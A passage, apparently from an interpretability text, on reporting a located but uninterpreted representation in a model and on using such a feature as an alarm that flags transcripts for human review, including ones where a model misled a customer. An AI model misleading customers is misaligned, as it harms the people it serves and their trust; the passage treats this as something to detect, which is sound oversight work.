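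Sometimes no one can find a pattern in the cases that predicts new ones. The auditor can then report the representation as located but not interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates claims that fit such a report from the stronger claim that an explanation predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Claims that fit include that information about a feature is present in the activations, or that intervening on the feature changes the model's behavior. The report can state where the representation is, which texts activate it, what effect steering it has compared with steering random directions, and which labels failed.

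Such a representation can still be useful for monitoring. If it is active in most transcripts where a model misled a customer and in few others, an alarm based on it could flag similar transcripts for human review. The alarm should have a neutral name, such as a feature number, because reviewers who see the word "deception" may stop checking whether anyone was deceived.
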